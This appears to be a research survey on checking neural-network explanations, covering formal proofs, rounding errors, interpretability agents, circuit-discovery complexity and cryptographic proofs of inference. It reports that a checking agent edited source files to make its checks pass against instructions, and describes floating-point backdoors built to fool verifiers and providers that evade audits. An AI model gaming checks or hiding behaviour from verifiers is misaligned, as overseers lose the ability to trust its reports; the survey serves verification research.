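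Andric proved in Lean the composition inequality, which combines the surrogate errors of single blocks into a bound on the error of the whole model. The theorem requires error limits that hold for every possible input, but Andric uses the largest errors measured on the recorded tokens, so the result is not a proof about new inputs. Even with valid limits, the bound would be too large to be informative. For the five TinyLlama blocks with published figures, the limits on how much a block can stretch distances range from 160,000 to 600,000. If every block had the lowest of these limits, the bound on the final error would exceed 10¹⁰⁶, while the largest error Andric measured was 2.13.

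### The program that does the checking

A computer-checked theorem doesn't guarantee that the program based on it is correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, to prove that a method for certifying image classifiers is correct. The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. Murray tested part of it against an older, verified program, and the results matched on three models.

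Gross and colleagues published no record of the calculations in their compact proofs, so a checker has to redo the calculations and trust the numerical software that runs them.

Checkers may also use AI agents, which adds risks. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although it had been told not to. The researchers restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes.

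### Exact proofs about networks that round

Like the compact proofs, most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in common 32-bit arithmetic, which can't store 2²⁴ + 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or weights.

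Murray tested this on a formally verified program that certifies that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a set distance of a given one. The program calculates exactly, but the classifiers it certifies round their calculations. For normally trained classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice.

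Murray then acted as a producer who controls the weights. In a digit classifier, Murray added a million to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes practically cancel out. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge values cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy hardly changed, at 98.33% compared with 98.40%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, a search found a nearby image that the classifier labeled differently, so those certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates in a second classifier and at least 370 in a third.

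Murray's method adds an allowance for rounding, and it rejected all of these false certificates. For the normally trained digit classifier, the allowance reduced the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5%. For a classifier of everyday objects, the share fell from 46% to 19%, though extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 33%.

Compact proofs need two allowances for rounding, ε′ for the network and ε for the program that calculates the bound. Gross and colleagues note that a calculated bound of b guarantees only b − ε − ε′.

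Rounding also depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers, which can vary with the hardware, the software and how many inputs it processes at once. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers with hidden neurons that detect these conditions. One classifier was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier setups they tested missed backdoors of this kind. The verifiers did catch another classifier, run on a graphics processor, that worked on images in batches of ten but failed when it received them one at a time.

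Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help here, because the network has no fault when it is computed exactly. The package therefore has to specify the precision, software, hardware and batch size, and the guarantee covers only that setup.

### From an English claim to a formal one

Somebody also has to decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as the English one. In one experiment, Andric weakened an MLP layer in TinyLlama to make the model refuse harmful requests more often. The test counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" and none of a list of harmful phrases. The number of refusals counted this way rose from zero to three out of 12. A checker can confirm that count, but a person has to read the answers to tell whether the model really refused.

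A label can also suggest a wider domain than the evidence covers. Researchers had described head 2.6 of the language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested the head on 150 general text samples, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Proof assistants reduce how much a person has to read. AI tools wrote most of Murray's Rocq proofs, and Murray audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements.

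### Which model is running

A hash identifies a file, but people usually reach a commercial model through a company's servers and can't see which file those servers are running. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier audit found that a third of the tested services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers could distinguish text from four models from text produced by compressed versions, which store each weight with fewer bits. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A proof about the original weights doesn't automatically cover the compressed ones.

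A dishonest company could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, which is another reason for the checker to choose the prompts. Or it could use the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out. Honest companies can fail such tests too, because several existing tests flag an ordinary change of settings as a different model (*CertClaim*, 2026).

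Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that can attest to what they are running. Companies would have to adopt them, and the checker would have to trust the hardware. Cryptographic proofs can show that a company used particular weights without revealing them, but they take a lot of computation for large models.

### Agents that explain circuits

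Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. This gave them a correct answer for each of 163 components, and the agents were unlikely to have read about these circuits in training. Their system, HyVE, receives a circuit and studies one component at a time:

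1. It inspects the component's attention and activations and summarises what it finds.
2. It proposes a role for the component.
3. It plans an intervention, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the proposal.

After a refutation, HyVE returns to the second step with the failed proposal as context. Khan and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as a more realistic case. There, the agent first proposed that one head carries the third number in a sum to the end of the prompt. Ablating the head didn't lower accuracy, so the agent then correctly proposed that the head is a backup for two others. If three proposals fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so the package should mark such cases.

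For each component, the agent chose one of five role labels and wrote a description. It also described the whole circuit's task. Two language models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. These grades agreed well with those of human raters.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role label | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
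| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common label would have been right 44% of the time. Newer models would probably do better. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions of Llama-3-8B correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often described a signal that merely correlated with the answer as a cause.

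The stronger models' first proposals usually followed from what they had observed. Most failures came later, when the planned test covered only part of the claim or the code crashed. But an agent can often get the right answer without testing anything. Skipping the third step lowered Claude's description score only from 0.58 to 0.51. On 31 of the circuits, the coding agent Claude Code identified the task as often without HyVE's steps as HyVE did, yet it intervened in only 15 cases. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, current tools for examining a model's internals have not clearly improved such agents' results.

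A checker has no reference answer to grade against for a network nobody has studied. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes swapping the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job. If they do, the model's output should hardly change. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping of heads in the name-copying circuit scored 0.21, an agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random ones averaged −0.28.

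### Errors a package would have exposed

Bai and colleagues used their checking agent on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. This standard is strict, because failing a single item in any of three runs counted, and one item checked for needless repetition in the code. But some of the errors were serious, and a complete package would have made them easy to find.

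| Error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| An agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without saying so. The full dataset gave 0.72 | The declared domain and a rerun |
| A report said the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance | A pass mark set in advance |
| Ablating a supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation | A comparison group |
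| A human-written project lacked the code for two experiments in its paper | An attempt to rerun it |
| Claude Code explained 16 of 31 circuits without an intervention | An empty field for the ablation rule |

A rerun would not expose other errors. One of Khan and colleagues' small transformers calculates what share of the tokens so far are x's. An agent wrote that one head attends mainly to the x's, when it attends equally to all earlier positions. One proposed test was to ablate this head and see whether the output changed, but it would change under either description. A checker could repeat that test and still accept the wrong explanation. To expose the error, the package would need to include the share of attention the head should give to the x's.

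## Is checking cheaper than producing?

Checking an explanation usually takes far less computation than finding it did. This is clearest for claims about listed inputs or about an average, because the checker only has to run some tests. Claims about every input are harder to check. For some networks, checking such a claim takes little computation, but complexity theory gives good reason to think that this isn't true for all networks.

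### Disagreeing somewhere and agreeing everywhere

Suppose a producer claims that a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on every input in the declared domain. If the claim is false, a single input on which the two differ is enough to disprove it. The checker runs both on that input and compares the answers, however long the input took to find. If the claim is true, the producer may have no comparably short proof, because agreement on a million inputs doesn't rule out a difference on an untested one.

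In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. "Do they disagree somewhere?" is in NP, so "Do they agree everywhere?" is in coNP. Some questions are in both, such as whether two colours are enough for a diagram, since a colouring proves a "yes" and an odd loop proves a "no".

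Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property. A fast method for an NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which most researchers believe is impossible. The proof turns logical formulas into networks:

1. For each clause, such as "a or b or not c", the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + 1 − c)). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false.
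2. The network adds up the results for all n clauses.
3. The verifier has to say whether any input makes the total equal n.

A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be true. (Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the proof adds a part that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x and requires a result between 0 and ε. As printed, this still allows x = 0.5, which gives 0. Requiring a result of exactly ε leaves only 0 and 1.)

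The argument extends to circuits if we add a final neuron that computes max(0, total − n + 1), which is 1 if the whole formula is true and 0 otherwise. A circuit that leaves out this neuron always outputs 0, so it agrees with the network on every input exactly when the formula can never be true. If such agreement always had a short certificate, so would the fact that a formula can never be true. NP would then equal coNP, which most researchers also doubt.

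### Finding a circuit and checking one

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified many questions that researchers ask about circuits. The results are for multilayer perceptrons, mostly with zero ablation and single neurons as components. The right-hand column below follows from the definitions.

| Question | Difficulty of answering it | Checking a proposed answer |
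|---|---|---|
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons match the network on a given input? | NP-complete | Run both once |
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons match it on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | No fast method known in general |
| Does the network's answer on a given input survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | One failing removal proves a "no"; no short certificate is known for every "yes" |
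| Which circuit matches on a given input and contains a known neuron that it can't lose? | Polynomial time | Run it with and without that neuron |

A small circuit that has to match on only one input is hard to find but easy to check, like the factors of a large number. If the circuit has to match on every input, checking is hard too. That problem has the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, ...?", which puts it in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is larger than NP. A producer can translate an NP-complete question into a logical formula and pass it to a solver that often works well, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that this method isn't available for circuits that have to match on every input.

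Finding a small matching circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, and even if the producer will accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest. An exception is testing the removal of neurons from a given set, which is feasible when the set is small. The number of combinations depends only on the size of the set, so 20 neurons require about a million runs, whatever the size of the network, while 60 neurons would require about 10¹⁸.

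The usual automatic methods remove one component at a time and run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these methods instead find quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many useless components. Shi and colleagues found surplus edges in published circuits, which fits this argument, although a poorly chosen score could also produce them.

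### Why a particular network may be easier

If the usual beliefs about NP are right, these results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they don't show that any particular network is hard. For example, if a network's last step adds two values that can't be negative, a one-line proof shows that its output is never below zero, however large the rest of the network is.

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU can be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The verifier still proved several properties, including that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. It could ignore many ReLUs because their state didn't affect the answer.

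An explanation can serve the same purpose. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues are short because somebody had noticed how the network splits into parts. But training isn't guaranteed to produce such structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have it, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence is mainly the poor record of automatic circuit-finding methods, which may be due more to the methods than to the networks. A producer who controls the weights could also deliberately build a hard formula into the network.

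When a verifier proves a claim about a whole region, it can record the proof for others to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes this record as a tree. Each branching point splits one ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases. At the end of each branch, only linear equations and bounds remain, and a list of multipliers shows that they contradict each other.

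In one of their examples, a network's output y satisfies f₂ + 2f₃ − y = 0, where f₂ and f₃ are ReLU outputs and so can't be negative. The question is whether y can be −1 or less. Multiplying the equation by −1 gives

−f₂ − 2f₃ + y = 0

If y were at most −1, the left-hand side would also be at most −1, so it couldn't equal 0. The checker needs only the multiplier and some arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes doing this arithmetic in exact fractions.

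The checker avoids the verifier's search but must still go through the whole proof tree. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the tree's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues removed steps that the final proof didn't use. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. This makes more proofs practical to check but doesn't remove the exponential growth.

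### What each side spends

The table compares one example of each method. "Unmeasured" means that people did the research and nobody published how long it took.

| Example | Producer's cost | Checker's cost | Growth with model size | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-head name-copying circuit, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* | Human research, unmeasured | 102 tests | Same number of tests, but each costs more | The heads restore at least 90% of the score on average |
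| Causal scrubbing of the parenthesis classifier | Human research, unmeasured | 2,000 scrubbed runs | Each run costs more, and a more detailed explanation may need exponentially more computation | How much performance survives the permitted swaps |
| Cubic proof for the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues | Human research, unmeasured | About 2²⁵ operations, plus reading the argument | Cube of the vocabulary size, against the fifth power for brute force | Accuracy of at least 95.3% over all sequences |
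| Certified CIFAR-10 circuit, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | About 50 minutes of computation | One verifier query of up to 45 seconds | Exponential in the worst case | The circuit stays within the tolerance near the chosen images |
| Three-edge quotation-mark circuit, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | Training on 1.3 billion tokens to remove normalization, other training, and unmeasured human research | About a minute | Grows with the circuit and the number of prompts | Four properties on 1,280 prompts |
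| The Alignment Research Center's proposed estimator (a conjecture) | About as much computation as training | The time of 1/ε² runs | Each run costs more | An estimated average, without proof |

In every row, checking probably takes much less work than producing, but only the certified image circuit allows a fair calculation of the difference. Finding that circuit took 72 queries, and confirming its tolerance takes one. Checking that it contains no useless filter would take more.

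For the other finished examples, the largest part of the effort, the researchers' working time, is unreported. Gross and colleagues list eight authors but don't say how long they worked. Somani reports more of the failures than most researchers do, including three rounds of circuit extraction and two retraining attempts of 10,000 steps each that didn't reach the required agreement, but doesn't give the hours either. The checker's reading time is also unreported. Gross and colleagues don't count the mathematical argument towards a proof's length, but a person who has to follow that argument might count it.

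Research also takes less work per model when people can reuse the result. Gross and colleagues applied what they had learned from one network to 150 others, and tested the approach on another 604 trained on sequences of other lengths. For a company that trains a new model every few months, an argument that carries over to new models would be far more useful than one that works for a single set of weights.

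Checking a claim can take little compute even if the explanation saved no work. Somani acknowledges that running all 1,280 prompts is enough to check whether the quotation-mark circuit's answers are right. The cubic proof, by contrast, uses knowledge of how the network is built to replace millions of runs with a much smaller calculation.

### Proving that a computation ran

A company that runs a model on its own servers can attach a cryptographic proof to an answer, showing that the promised model produced it. Checking this proof takes the customer much less work than rerunning the model.

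Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication shows how checking a result can take less computation than producing it. The company says Y = WX. Instead of multiplying W by X, the customer picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares Yr with W(Xr). For matrices with 768 rows and columns, each comparison takes about 1.8 million multiplications instead of 450 million. If Y is wrong, each random vector exposes the error with a probability of at least one half, so the chance that 20 vectors all fail to expose it is less than one in a million.

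Interactive proofs extend this idea to whole computations by having the checker send random challenges that are very likely to expose a false calculation. Succinct proofs replace the exchange with one short file. The company also publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a hash fixes a file, so the checker doesn't need the weights themselves.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to check it, with a proof file of 183 kB. Checking is much faster than producing the proof, but producing it takes far more work than an ordinary run of the model. Even for GPT-2 small, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that producing a proof takes 104 seconds for 16 tokens, and *NanoZK* (2026) projects about 14 minutes on different hardware, with proofs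 of around 3.6 kB for each part of the network.

Proving time can grow more slowly than the model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a model with 104 times as many parameters took 8.3 times as long to prove, for the operations the system covers. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from Llama-2-13B would take 18 days, and judges such proofs impractical for commercial use. But that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied proving time by only about 1.8, so proving many tokens together should be much faster.

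In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduce the work further by proving only part of the computation. They divide a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts, and the company commits to the activations at every boundary. After that, a random draw selects three parts, which the company has to prove along with the two that contain the prompt and the answer. The proof took 1,259 seconds to produce and 46 seconds to check.

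If exactly one of the other 161 parts is false, the draw has a 3/161 (1.9%) probability of catching it. Reaching a 50% chance of catching it would take 37 independent audits. The random draw also has to depend on something the company can't know when it commits. Otherwise, the company can invent activations, work out which parts the draw will select, and start again until the draw misses the invented ones. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

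None of this shows whether an explanation is right, or even whether the model works. These proofs need whole-number arithmetic, so Lim and Yong convert each model to a rounded version and prove statements about that version. An early conversion of TinyLlama stored the residual stream with too few bits, and the model produced nonsense. A proof that this version had run correctly would still have been valid. After the fix, the rounded model chose the same next token as the original at about 85% of the positions tested.

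A succinct proof could still help someone check an explanation of a secret model. A company could prove that it ran an ablation test on the committed weights and that a circuit kept 87% of the score. With a proof system that also hides the weights, it could prove that it ran the program behind a compact proof, giving the checker a guaranteed accuracy without revealing the network. The checker would know that the 87% came from the stated calculation, but would still have to decide what that figure means.

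### What makes machine-checked mathematics work

In 2026, AI systems write long mathematical proofs in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system or know how it found the argument. A failed attempt takes some of the producer's time, but the kernel rejects it.

Neural network verifiers are starting to output proofs that a simpler program can check. A mature verifier is a large, heavily optimized program that nobody could realistically prove correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that if the verifier outputs a proof, only the much simpler proof checker has to be reliable. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first formally certified checker of this kind, which confirms the multipliers and the tree of cases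 in proofs from Marabou, a widely used verifier. Verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees don't have such a checker yet, partly because their proofs would need formal libraries for probability theory.

A reliable kernel is useful only if people have agreed on what it should check. "For every number n, there is a prime larger than n" has one meaning once "number" and "prime" are defined in Lean. Someone has to read those definitions, because the kernel would also accept a proof about a badly defined "prime". But many mathematical problems were stated precisely decades before anyone solved them, so whoever proves one doesn't decide what counts as success.

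Some claims about networks are equally exact. "The average accuracy over these sequences is at least 95.3%" is a mathematical statement once someone has specified the weights and the arithmetic. So is "the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's on this region". A claim about intermediate steps can be exact too, if the producer fixes in advance how to translate activations into features. "This head copies the name" isn't exact, because researchers haven't agreed on a definition of copying or a test for it. They also tend to formalize such claims after exploring the model, when they already know which versions are true.

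Even an exact statement about a network is longer than most theorems. The statement about primes fits on one line, but a statement about GPT-2 small includes 124 million weights, and a checker has to process all of them or rely on a commitment to them. Without a commitment, checking therefore takes at least as much computation as reading the model, though it can still take much less than testing every input.

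A regulator can state exactly how often a model must refuse requests drawn from a given distribution. Stating why the model refuses them would require agreed definitions of the features and steps involved, which researchers don't have yet.
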